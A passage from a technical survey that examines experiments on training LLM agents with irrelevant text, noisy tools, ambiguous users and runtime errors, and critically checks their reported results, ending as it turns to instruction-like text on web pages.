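False documents, like the earlier prefix about Munich, are not strictly distractors, but the two projects show that a designer has to decide when a model should trust its input. A medical assistant should follow a new guideline that contradicts its memory and reject a document that is wrong. Training with random documents teaches neither behavior, because nothing in them conflicts with what the model remembers.

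The evidence on clean performance is mixed. Misrahi and colleagues found that training with distractors lowered average clean accuracy across all their datasets from 50% to 49% with short example answers, and from 60% to 58% with fuller ones. *Lost in the Noise* reports higher clean scores after GRPO with the rationale-aware reward. Its training set also included clean questions and questions with useful hints, and a model that ignored the hints would have missed the extra reward. This mix is a sensible way to reduce the risk of lower clean accuracy, but without a control trained only on clean questions, it's unclear whether the distractors contributed to the higher scores.

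## Agents trained with irrelevant text added to their observations

Unlike a model that reads a set of documents once to answer a question, an LLM agent reads new text after every action, and much of it may be irrelevant to the task. Liu and colleagues at Meta tried the most direct equivalent of domain randomization for such agents. They trained each agent in one text environment, with or without irrelevant sentences in its observations, and tested it in others. Agents trained with the irrelevant sentences usually did better in these tests than agents trained without them. But the tests contained no added distractors, and nearly all the agents still did worse in the other environments than they had before training.

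### Four environments and two starting points

The environments were:

- WebShop, an imitation online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, which it reads as a list of coordinates
- ALFWorld, a simulated house with tasks such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with tasks such as finding out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity

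Each observation comes with a list of possible actions, and the agent reasons in writing before it chooses one. Liu and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task. It received 10 points for a success and none for a failure, and lost 0.1 points for each invalid action.

Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, at first solved only 3.1% of SciWorld tasks, too few for reinforcement learning to work. They therefore made a second checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by briefly training it with SFT on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, which raised its SciWorld score to 18.0%. They ran most of the experiments from both checkpoints. Only Sokoban was completely new to the second checkpoint, because the SFT examples had covered the other three environments.

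### Better in one environment, worse in the others

Training worked well in the environment where it took place. In ALFWorld, for example, the first checkpoint's success rate rose from 25.8% to 73.0%. But training lowered success in other environments in 16 of the 18 combinations of checkpoint, training environment and test environment. Training in ALFWorld, for instance, cut success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. In the other two combinations, success on Sokoban rose by 1.5 points or less.

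Liu and colleagues emphasize that training on Sokoban led to stronger generalization in SciWorld than training in the more realistic ALFWorld. The success rate in SciWorld was 13.0% after training on Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, but the model had scored 18.0% before either kind of training, so "stronger generalization" here means a smaller drop in performance.

Such damage isn't inevitable. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Average success in the unseen environments rose by 3.3 and 3.4 points. After training in ALFWorld, the larger model improved on WebShop from 28.6% to 34.3%, while Llama had lost more than half of its WebShop score. Some scores still fell sharply. Training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the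 available actions at every step, cut the larger model's WebShop score to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues suspect that the model had come to depend on the list. The two projects used different models and prompts, so it's unclear why agents usually improved in one and got worse in the other.

### Sticky mugs, advertisements and unreachable rubble

Liu and colleagues call their method state information augmentation:

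s′ = Augment(s, δ, ε)

Here, s is the original description of the situation, δ is irrelevant text, and ε sets how much of it to add. The agent reads s′, while the environment still runs on s.

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has to put two knives in a drawer and reads that the room contains a fridge, a countertop and five drawers. The program might add that a sticky mug is near the sink. The best next action is still to look for a knife. In WebShop, the program adds advertisements, trivial product details and fake search results. In Sokoban, it adds objects such as rubble or a broken crate at coordinates the player can't reach.

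Too little extra text may have no noticeable effect, and too much can make the task too hard to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the amount until success in the training environment drops significantly. Their final settings added about 25 sentences to each ALFWorld observation for the first checkpoint and 16 for the second. They added eight lines in Sokoban and two short pieces of text to a WebShop product page.

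For the first checkpoint, all rollouts contained the extra text. For the second, the program added text to each rollout with a probability of 50%, which seemed to help the agent keep its performance in the training environment. Including clean rollouts also suits GRPO, because some of them may still succeed when the distractors make all the others fail.

Many of these distractors are easy to recognize. The Sokoban additions include the word "unreachable", and some of the fake products carry a warning that the agent can't select them. An agent could learn to skip anything with such a label. Other additions may be misleading rather than irrelevant. The list of extra objects for ALFWorld includes knives, and the published procedure includes no rule against adding an object that the task requires, so an agent looking for a knife could read about one that doesn't exist.

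### Success rates with and without the extra text

Each pair in the table gives the success rate after ordinary training, then the rate after training with distractors. Every score comes from an environment other than the one used for reinforcement learning, and the "None" rows show the checkpoints before reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
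|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| | ALFWorld | | 15.2% → 23.8% | 14.0% → 11.2% | |
| | WebShop | 10.8% → 17.8% | | 12.8% → 11.0% | |
| | Sokoban | 20.5% → 21.2% | 15.0% → 24.8% | | |
| Second | None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| | ALFWorld | | 30.5% → 30.3% | 9.8% → 11.0% | 10.0% → 12.5% |
| | WebShop | 17.0% → 25.8% | | 9.0% → 11.8% | 13.8% → 15.5% |
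| | Sokoban | 20.0% → 20.8% | 34.0% → 37.0% | | 13.0% → 13.0% |

Training with distractors raised 11 of the 15 scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. The agents' success rates in their own training environments stayed within 4 points of those after ordinary training, so the distractors didn't protect the other skills simply by making the agents learn less.

To summarize the effect, Liu and colleagues define

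change = Σ_e (A_e − B_e) / Σ_e B_e

where A_e is the success rate in unseen environment e after training with distractors and B_e is the rate after ordinary training. For the first checkpoint trained in ALFWorld, this gives

(23.8 + 11.2 − 15.2 − 14.0) / (15.2 + 14.0) = 5.8 / 29.2 ≈ 19.9%

but the published figure is 32.6%. The other two figures for the first checkpoint are also too high, while those for the second follow from the formula.

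The three high figures match a different quantity, the share of the earlier loss that the distractors recovered. Before training, the first checkpoint's scores on WebShop and Sokoban added up to 46.9. Ordinary training in ALFWorld reduced the sum to 29.2, a loss of 17.7. Training with distractors recovered 5.8 of that, or about 33%. All six results look like this:

| Checkpoint | Trained in | Published change | Change by the formula | Share of loss recovered |
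|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 32.6% | 19.9% | 33% |
| | WebShop | 35.5% | 22.0% | 35% |
| | Sokoban | 42.5% | 29.6% | 43% |
| Second | ALFWorld | 7.0% | 7.0% | 17% |
| | WebShop | 33.4% | 33.4% | 94% |
| | Sokoban | 5.7% | 5.7% | 34% |

Liu and colleagues probably switched measures partway through. This would also explain why they report drops of more than 200% in another experiment, since a success rate can't fall by more than 100% under their formula. The abstract on the ICLR website contains no numbers, so it doesn't correct the error.

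Another inconsistency is harder to explain. The agents with ordinary training in ALFWorld score 15.2% and 30.5% on WebShop in the main results, but 10.8% and 17.8% in a comparison of the two checkpoints. With the lower scores, the formula would give changes of 41% and 43% for ALFWorld instead of 19.9% and 7.0%. The effect has the same direction either way, but its size is very uncertain.

### A smaller loss instead of a new skill

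After training with distractors, 14 of the 15 scores were still below their levels before reinforcement learning. The exception was the second checkpoint trained in WebShop, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8% in ALFWorld but had already been trained on some ALFWorld examples during SFT. The method mostly limits the damage that narrow training does to other abilities, which could still be useful to a developer who has only one training environment. There would be less damage to limit in Xi and colleagues' models, which usually gained from such training.

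On Sokoban, the first checkpoint scored slightly lower after training with distractors than after ordinary training, both when it had trained in ALFWorld (11.2% against 14.0%) and when it had trained in WebShop (11.0% against 12.8%). These differences may be due to chance. All the starting scores correspond to whole numbers of successes in 128 attempts (16 in 128 is 12.5%). If that was the sample size, the standard error of the starting Sokoban score is about 3 points.

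In some cases, written reasoning had a much larger effect than distractors. When Liu and colleagues trained the second checkpoint in ALFWorld without letting it reason before acting, its WebShop score was 1.0% instead of 30.5%. Distractors changed the same score by only 0.2 points. For the first checkpoint, turning off reasoning raised success in ALFWorld from 73.0% to 77.0%. An agent can apparently learn shortcuts that work very well in one environment but fail in others.

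### No distractors in the tests

Liu and colleagues argue that irrelevant text forces an agent to pick out what matters and makes it less reliant on patterns specific to one environment. If so, the agents should also be harder to distract, but the published tests didn't check this because they all used the ordinary versions of the environments. None tested the agents with new household objects in ALFWorld (an in-family test) or with a different kind of irrelevant text (a held-out-family test). The experiment measures transfer to new tasks, which could improve because an agent keeps more of its old skills, even if it gets no better at ignoring distractors.

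The results are weak evidence that the agents learned to ignore irrelevant text in general. Training with distractors raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on WebShop, where pages are full of products the customer doesn't want, but lowered them by 0.2 on Sokoban, where descriptions contain little that is irrelevant. The average gains were 4.3 points on ALFWorld and 1.4 on SciWorld. However, ordinary training had also damaged WebShop scores the most and Sokoban scores the least, so there was more to recover on WebShop.

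An experimenter could test directly, with little new material, whether resistance to distraction generalizes. To illustrate their method, Liu and colleagues suggest telling an agent in ALFWorld that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The experimenter could train one agent with sticky mugs as distractors and another with no distractors, then test both with the shopping page. If the first agent lost a smaller share of its distractor-free performance than the second, its resistance would have carried over to another family of distractors.

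### Does richer information explain the results?

Liu and colleagues got the idea of adding text from a comparison of their four environments. They ranked the trained agents in each test environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total means that training did less damage elsewhere. They then looked for properties of the training environments that matched the ranking. For the second checkpoint, the figures were:

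| Trained in | Sum of ranks | Average length of description | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 3 | 2,851 characters | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 5 | 3,114 characters | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 6 | 3,063 characters | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 1,572 characters | 42.0 |

They concluded that agents keep more of their other abilities when the training environment has rich descriptions and requires complex planning. They measured richness by length and planning by the number of steps. They acknowledged that four environments can give only an indication, but the evidence looks even weaker than that, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits four environments when there are two properties to work with. The ranking also depends on the checkpoint, since ALFWorld and Sokoban tied when training started from the first one.

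The two measures are also crude. A failed attempt counts as 50 steps, so the average mostly shows how often the model fails. At Sokoban's starting success rate of 14.1%, failures would account for about 43 of the 44 steps. The length of the Sokoban description is a poor guide to how much information it contains. In a published example, the list of objects takes up only about 400 characters, and most of the rest consists of rules that never change and a copy of the previous list. A drawing of the same 6 × 6 grid would need 36 symbols. *State Design Matters* (Wong et al., 2026) also found that the way a situation is represented strongly affects a model's performance, separately from the information available to it.

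The environments differ in other ways that could explain the ranking. According to *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (2025), Sokoban descriptions are far less familiar to language models than those of ALFWorld or WebShop. Training on Sokoban's unusual text might therefore interfere less with what a model has already learned about houses and shops.

Liu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the Sokoban agent forgot less only because it had learned less. They trained it for twice as long, until its gain on Sokoban exceeded the ALFWorld agent's gain in ALFWorld (68.4 points against 60.6). The Sokoban agent still did better on WebShop, at 36.9% against 30.5%. But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%, so it lost the advantage that the abstract uses as its main example.

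Adding text to an environment is a better experiment than comparing four environments, because everything else stays the same. It shows that the extra text helped, but not that richer descriptions were the reason. For the second checkpoint, a couple of short additions to product pages in WebShop came with a 33.4% improvement, while 16 extra sentences in ALFWorld came with a 7.0% improvement. If the amount of information were the main factor, we would expect the larger addition to come with the larger improvement. The variety of the text or its irrelevance might matter more than its length. Adding the same meaningless sentence every time, or adding useful details instead of useless ones, would help separate these explanations.

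### Varying the tasks instead of the clutter

Instead of adding irrelevant text, a designer can vary the tasks themselves, so that the agent can't succeed by repeating a routine. Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025), in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, did this with a program called RandomWorld, which generates software tools and tasks as follows:

1. It chooses what kinds of data a tool takes and returns from 73 basic types, such as a film title, a month or a price.
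2. A language model invents a name and description for the tool and rates how realistic it is. The program discards about 89% of the candidates.
3. To build a task, the program chains two to eight tool calls so that each one contributes to the final answer.
4. A language model writes an instruction for the chain, and the program keeps the task only if a model can solve it.

One tool might return the product at a given position in a shopping cart, and another might return a product's price. A task could be to find the total price of the last two items in the cart. The tools generate their outputs at random but return the same output for a repeated input, so they are more dependable than the tools in projects that deliberately add noise to tool results.

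Sullivan and colleagues trained models on 12,000 such tasks with 556 tools. They tested them on generated tasks with 75 new tools and on two existing benchmarks, ToolQA and NESTFUL. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Liu and colleagues used, the success rates were:

| Training | New RandomWorld tools | ToolQA, easy | ToolQA, hard | NESTFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 23.6% | 1.5% | 16% |
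| GRPO | 72.1% | 25.1% | 2.3% | 10% |
| SFT | 85.5% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 4% |

The agents learned to use tools they had never seen, but little of this improvement carried over to the other benchmarks. SFT gave the best score on RandomWorld but did the most harm on easy ToolQA questions and NESTFUL. Qwen2.5-7B fared better, with SFT raising its success rate from 10.9% to 71.4% on the new tools and from 28% to 32% on NESTFUL. More variety also helped mainly on RandomWorld's test. Using only a quarter of the tasks lowered the score of Qwen trained by GRPO from 53.6% to 34.8% on that test, but changed its results on easy ToolQA questions and NESTFUL by only about 1 point.

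A larger project had more success on outside benchmarks. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 small applications, such as shops and travel services, each with its own database and about 35 tools. They trained Qwen3 models on 526 of them. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, which tests tool calls; from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

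When Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on only 10 environments, its performance on the benchmarks dropped severely. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. The drop with 10 resembles the losses Liu and colleagues found after training in one environment. These results suggest that varied tasks can turn a loss into a gain, which distractors almost never did.

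The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents in the larger project used tools through the same interface in training and testing. Their tests were therefore a smaller change than going from Sokoban to a shop. The models also differ, and Xi and colleagues' Qwen models usually gained even from a single environment. Results also depend on more than the number of environments. EnvScaler, a rival method with 191 environments, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score to 39.4% but lowered its BFCLv3 score to 36.8.

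These projects provide little evidence on whether varied tasks make an agent harder to distract. RandomWorld lists randomly chosen irrelevant tools beside the ones each task requires, but Sullivan and colleagues kept their proportion fixed, so the effect of these distractors is unknown. An experiment could test whether varying the number of environments or the amount of irrelevant text builds resistance to distraction, and whether the two work better together, by varying both and then testing every agent with a new kind of distractor.

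## Agents trained with faulty tools and unclear users

The irrelevant sentences in the previous experiments never changed what an agent could do, but real tools sometimes fail, and real customers forget details or contradict themselves. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added such problems to training, a method they call NoisyAgent. Under noise, their agents lost a smaller share of their performance than agents given the same training without noise. But most of the test noise was of the kinds used in training. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues provides more useful evidence that resistance carries over to something new, because it left runtime errors out of training.

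### Seven kinds of noise

NoisyAgent's tasks are mostly customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up orders, change bookings or issue refunds. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, adds noise by changing the customer's behavior before the conversation starts and altering some of the tool results during it. The customer's goal stays the same, so the task should remain solvable.

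Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of user noise and four kinds of tool noise. They call for different responses:

| Noise | What it is | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous user | Missing information | Ask |
| Inconsistent user | Conflicting information | Check which request holds |
| Redundant user | Distractor | Ignore the extra details |
| Failed tool call | Error | Try again or find another way |
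| Incomplete tool result | Missing information | Get the rest |
| Misleading tool result | Error | Check it against something else |
| Redundant tool result | Distractor | Ignore the extra details |

Only the two redundant kinds of noise are distractors. Ignoring the others would often be a mistake, since an agent that disregards an error message may tell a customer that a refund went through when it didn't. Better scores with this mix of noise could therefore come from asking, checking and retrying rather than from ignoring irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for each kind of noise, so it's unclear how much the distractors contributed to the results.

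Other projects teach recovery from errors more directly. *PALADIN* (2025) describes training on more than 50,000 examples in which tools fail and the agent recovers. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) uses the agent's own mistakes instead of invented ones. When a tool call fails, the program adds an explanation of the error and lets the agent make several new attempts from that point. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of multi-turn tool use from 42.75% to 46.75%.

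### Separate advantages and a rising noise level

Chen and colleagues based their method on GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares several rollouts of the same task. Some of these rollouts are clean and the rest contain noise. Each rollout's reward is compared only with others in its own group:

A_i = ( R_i − mean_clean ) / std_clean for a clean rollout i

A_j = ( R_j − mean_noisy ) / std_noisy for a noisy rollout j

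Suppose three of four clean rollouts succeed, but only one of four noisy ones does. If the program pooled all eight, every success would get an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a clean success gets +0.58 and a noisy success +1.73, so the agent learns more from the noisy success, which is rarer. A clean failure gets −1.73 and a noisy one only −0.58, because failure was more common under noise.

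Grouping clean and noisy rollouts separately also avoids penalizing the agent for the noise. If all the clean rollouts succeed and all the noisy ones fail, pooling them would discourage everything the agent did under noise, even sensible actions. With separate groups, all the advantages are zero.

Training begins without noise. For each type of noise, the program then tracks the gap

Δ = success rate in clean rollouts − success rate in noisy rollouts

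When the gap falls below 0.05, the program makes that noise more severe and applies it to a larger share of rollouts, up to half. For example, it raises the noise when the success rates are 60% and 56%, but not when they are 60% and 52%.

Automatic domain randomization widened the robot hand's training ranges only after good performance at the edge of a range. NoisyAgent's rule requires only a small gap between clean and noisy performance, so an agent that nearly always fails can also meet it. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 1.75% of clean travel-booking tasks and 0.75% of noisy ones. This gap of one percentage point is well below the threshold, even though noise removed more than half of the successes. Starting without noise reduces this problem because it gives the agent time to become competent first.

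### Results for two sizes of model

The tests covered six areas. Retail, airline and telecom tasks came from τ²-Bench, and food delivery, in-store services and travel from VitaBench, a similar benchmark. The control was ordinary GSPO, with the same starting model and number of training steps but no noise. This is a better control than many of the experiments with documents and distractors had. The table shows average success rates over four attempts per task, with the last three columns averaged over all six areas:

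| Model | Training | Retail, clean | Retail, noisy | Relative loss | All areas, clean | All areas, noisy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.3% | 24.1% | 32% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| | Without noise | 46.5% | 31.8% | 32% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| | With noise | 47.6% | 36.4% | 24% | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 49.1% | 31.1% | 37% | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
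| | Without noise | 58.6% | 37.7% | 36% | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| | With noise | 60.3% | 43.2% | 28% | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

In retail, for example, the relative losses of the smaller model are

no training: (35.31 − 24.12) / 35.31 ≈ 32%

training without noise: (46.49 − 31.80) / 46.49 ≈ 32%

training with noise: (47.59 − 36.40) / 47.59 ≈ 24%

Ordinary training made the agent much better at its tasks but no more resistant to noise. Training with noise reduced the relative loss in score under noise and slightly raised the score without noise. The benefit varied by area. The smaller model's relative loss fell from 25% to 3% in food delivery but only from 35% to 32% for in-store services.

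In noisy retail tasks, the noise-trained agent made 11.4 tool calls per conversation, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, and wrote about twice as much to the customer. In one task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from separate orders. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The noise-trained agent processed the return for both items.

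Chen and colleagues looked at the 23 retail tasks that the noise-trained agent completed under noise and the untrained model didn't. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but failed to take the final action. They conclude that noise mainly disrupts the step from understanding to action. But ordinary training might also have taught the model to take that action, so a comparison with the GSPO agent would have been more informative.

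### Noise in some rollouts or in all of them

In an ablation on food delivery tasks, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The success rates of Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Noisy | Clean | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% | 3% |
| Noise at a fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% | 7% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% | 25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% | 10% |
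| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% | 15% |

The agent trained with noise in every rollout performed worse than the agent trained without noise, and barely better than the untrained model. But its relative loss was only 10%, less than half that of the agent trained without noise.

Part of the drop may have come from losing the schedule, since there is no gap to measure without clean rollouts. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they set the noise level in that case. The schedule seems to matter less than the mixture, since fixing the difficulty lowered the score by only 1.5 points. The scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which fits 100 tasks with four attempts each. If so, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance.

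### The same kinds of noise in training and testing

The noisy tests came from *AgentNoiseBench*, published in February 2026. Eight of its twelve authors also worked on NoisyAgent. To create the noise, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite customer messages and tool results. They repeatedly adjusted its instructions to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions for every model. The test is therefore harsher than random accidents, though milder than an attack tailored to each model.

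The categories largely match those used in training:

| Training noise in NoisyAgent | Test noise in AgentNoiseBench |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous user | Ambiguous instructions |
| Inconsistent user | Inconsistent instructions |
| Redundant user | Redundant information |
| | Topic drift |
| | Boundary probing |
| Failed tool call | Execution failures |
| Incomplete tool result | Incomplete responses |
| Misleading tool result | Erroneous outputs, misleading signals |
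| Redundant tool result | Redundant information |

Topic drift (the customer changes the subject) and boundary probing (the customer tests the limits of what the agent knows) are the only noise families that training might have left out. Even that is doubtful, because an appendix to the NoisyAgent paper lists a fourth kind of user noise, "out-of-scope", without explaining it. The published results combine all the categories, so no test in the paper isolates a family that training left out. NoisyAgent's results are therefore in-family results, with noise from a different generator.

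The test tasks may not have been new to the agents either. The main text describes training in synthetic environments, but the appendix states that the training tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, in the same six areas as the tests. It doesn't explain how the researchers separated training tasks from test tasks. Any overlap would also raise the control's scores, so the comparison between the two kinds of training remains fair, but the absolute scores may be too high.

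*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced NoisyAgent with Qwen3-8B and tested it on other tool-use benchmarks. The reproduction scored below the untrained model on BFCL V4 (35.6 against 40.4), slightly below it on ACEBench (52.0 against 54.0) and slightly above it on ToolSandbox (71.5 against 69.1). The large gains in customer service did not carry over to these tasks. This resembles the damage from training in a single text environment, but without a matching GSPO agent it's impossible to tell whether the noise reduced or increased that damage. A rival team's reproduction is also weaker evidence than the original model would be, but no one has released that model.

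AgentNoiseBench gives some idea of how much distractors matter compared with other noise. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%, and tool noise did more harm than user noise. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 81% on τ²-Bench to 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Failed tool calls did the most harm, while redundant and incomplete results did less. Noise also hurt most models more in the middle of a task than at the start or the end. The newest of these models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

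The detailed scores support the view that redundant talk is a fairly mild problem. In retail, redundant talk from the customer lowered the tested models' scores by an average of 11% relative to the clean score, while ambiguous requests lowered them by 25%. In food delivery, 13 of 17 model versions scored higher with redundant talk than without it, which is hard to explain unless the extra talk contained hints or the results vary a lot by chance.

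Some of the figures look unreliable. In the airline tasks, each of the 16 model versions has exactly the same score with boundary probing as without noise, which is unlikely unless the noise wasn't active or someone copied the numbers. Wang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity does limited harm and that contradiction does the most, but in the retail tasks ambiguity was the most harmful kind of user noise for every model.

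### Noise training in a large production model

NoisyAgent's models are small, but its main ideas had already been used at a much larger scale. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company whose researchers worked on both NoisyAgent and AgentNoiseBench, trained LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 with user and tool noise. This open model has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time. According to the Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, reinforcement learning took place in over 10,000 environments covering more than 20 domains. As in NoisyAgent, the noise became harder as the gap between clean and noisy performance closed. The results were:

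| Training | VitaBench, clean | VitaBench, noisy | Relative loss | τ²-Bench, clean | τ²-Bench, noisy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 6.3 | 37% | 78.8 | 58.8 | 25% |
| Without noise | 28.6 | 13.3 | 53% | 87.1 | 62.2 | 29% |
| With noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 30% | 88.2 | 67.1 | 24% |

Ordinary training raised the relative loss on both benchmarks, while noise training lowered it slightly without reducing the clean scores. The method evidently works in a very large model trained on many kinds of task, so the benefit isn't limited to small models trained on narrow tasks.

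The LongCat report gives few details about the noise. It describes tool noise as failures, inconsistent responses and partial results, and user noise as ambiguity and variability. None of these is clearly a distractor. The report doesn't give separate results for each kind of noise or mention leaving any kind out of training. The evidence that noise training works at scale therefore mostly concerns errors and unclear requests.

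### Runtime errors left out of training

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to choose software tools under 16 kinds of disturbance, which covered typing errors and rephrasings, duplicate or similar tools, and misleading labels. They deliberately excluded one whole group from training, runtime errors such as timeouts, rate limits and malformed results. At test time, the agent's first tool call always produced one of these errors, and the agent could then try again. They trained the control with the same method on clean examples.

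Their published scores, converted to accuracies, are:

| Training | Clean | With runtime errors | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% | 39% |
| SFT, clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 96% |
| GRPO, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 49% |
| GRPO, other disturbances | 64.3% | 41.2% | 36% |

Compared with the GRPO control, training on the other disturbances closed about 27% of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under runtime errors. Among these projects, this is the clearest result for a language-model agent on a family of disturbances held out of training. It is consistent with the partial transfer to misleading labels that the same researchers found.

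The untrained model's relative loss was 39%, so clean GRPO had made the agent more vulnerable to errors, and training with disturbances mostly prevented that damage. With 199 test questions, the remaining difference between 39% and 36% is too small to be meaningful. The main effect of Liu and colleagues' irrelevant text was likewise to limit the harm that narrow training did to other skills. SFT did by far the most damage, perhaps because its examples taught the model to make one tool call but not what to do next.

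Persistence seems to be what carried over. Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures into cases where the agent gave up, which fell from 380 to about 240 of the 1,194 attempts, and cases where it made a wrong call, which rose from 428 to about 462. The agent trained with disturbances tried again more often, and it was frequently right when it did.

Persistence is useful after a timeout, but it has little to do with ignoring irrelevant information, and it isn't always the right response to an error. The test gives full credit for retrying with the correct tool even after an authorization error, although Dong and colleagues point out in their own list of errors that repeating a call doesn't fix missing permission. A real agent would need to get new credentials or ask someone.

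Training with distractors didn't make the agent more resistant to them, although it did become more resistant to a family of disturbances it had never trained on. Six of the 16 training disturbances added duplicate or similar tools to the list. These lowered accuracy by 14.3 points after clean training and by 14.7 points after training with disturbances. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model with 3 billion parameters is too small to tell such tools apart.

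In this experiment, training only on disturbed examples did not reduce clean accuracy, whereas noise in every rollout severely hurt performance in NoisyAgent. The disturbances here were milder and each task needed only one decision, which may explain the difference. In a long conversation, harsh noise can leave the agent with few successes to learn from. The experiment tested one small model and no long tasks, so it doesn't show how agents that work through many steps would respond to a new kind of noise.

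### Obvious errors in training, subtle ones in testing

Dong and colleagues come close to such a test with longer tasks. They collected 24,510 error messages from agents at work and sorted them into eight families, including unavailable servers, denied permission and timeouts. During training, they replaced some tool results with errors from these families. They then tested the agent on AgentNoiseBench, which also contains misleading and incomplete results that are harder to detect because nothing in their format reveals a problem.

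The trained agent, a version of Qwen3-8B, had its largest lead over two comparison models when tools returned misleading results. On τ²-Bench with tool noise, it scored 38.4%, compared with 20.8% for EnvScaler-8B, which had trained in clean synthetic environments, and 14.1% for the untrained model. Without noise, the three scored 62.1%, 37.9% and 26.2%. Noise cut the agent's score by 38% in relative terms, EnvScaler-8B's by 45% and the untrained model's by 46%, so most of the agent's advantage came from being better at the tasks even without noise.

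The experiment can't show that training on obvious errors taught the agent to spot subtle ones, because the method also includes advice drawn from comparing successful and failed attempts, examples of recovery, and corrections from a simulated user. Some of those corrections are deliberately wrong, which gives the agent practice handling misleading information. The published ablations remove other parts of the method but never the injected errors. When the researchers varied the share of noisy rollouts in the reinforcement learning stage, performance hardly changed, so the errors at that stage may have contributed little.

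*When to Intervene?* (2026) examines how agents recover from errors within a single task. Recovering from one error helped agents recover from later errors of the same type, but there was little evidence that it helped with other types. No training took place between the errors, so the result concerns what an agent can learn during a task, not what it keeps afterwards. It is still consistent with recovery skills being fairly specific.

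None of these experiments trains a multi-step agent on some kinds of irrelevant text and tests it on another kind. Researchers could use AgentNoiseBench's categories to run a test like the one suggested for the Bangla arithmetic problems, leaving redundant tool results out of training and then testing the agent on them.

### Disturbing the model instead of its surroundings

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that disturbs the agent's own computation rather than its tools or users. The researchers were concerned with what happens when developers compress an agent to make it cheaper to run. Removing 20% of the channels in certain layers nearly eliminated an agent's ability to shop in WebShop.

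During training, their method multiplies the signal h in each of these channels by a random factor close to 1:

h′ = (1 + ξ) · h, with ξ drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Channels that strongly affect performance get a smaller σ. The reason is that noise makes the effect of each training step less predictable. Wang and colleagues proved that a step improves the disturbed agent with probability at least 1 − β if

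m ≥ √( (1 − β)/β ) · s

where m is a lower bound on the average improvement and s is a bound on its standard deviation across disturbances. For a 90% chance of improvement, β is 0.1 and the square root is 3, so the average improvement must be at least three times the standard deviation. Less noise in sensitive channels keeps s small. NoisyAgent's mixture of clean and noisy rollouts addresses the same problem in a less formal way, by limiting how much noise can disrupt learning.

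The agents trained with random noise in their channels and were then tested with other kinds of damage, including removed channels and less precise numbers. They kept more of their performance than ordinarily trained agents. This has the form of a held-out-family test, but the families are kinds of damage to the model, and the web pages and room descriptions stayed clean.

A distractor also changes the signals inside a model, so this training might make an agent a little harder to distract. But it prepares the model for small random changes in many channels, and a tempting advertisement could push many channels in the same direction at once.

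## Pop-up windows and text that looks like an instruction

An advertisement on a web page usually contains a request, such as to click or buy something. Irrelevant documents and images can lead a model to a wrong answer, but a request can lead it to start a different task. To resist the request, the model has to determine whose requests to follow as well as what is relevant. This might make general resistance easier to learn, since the rule "do only what the user asks" applies however a request is worded.

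### Four kinds of distracting screen

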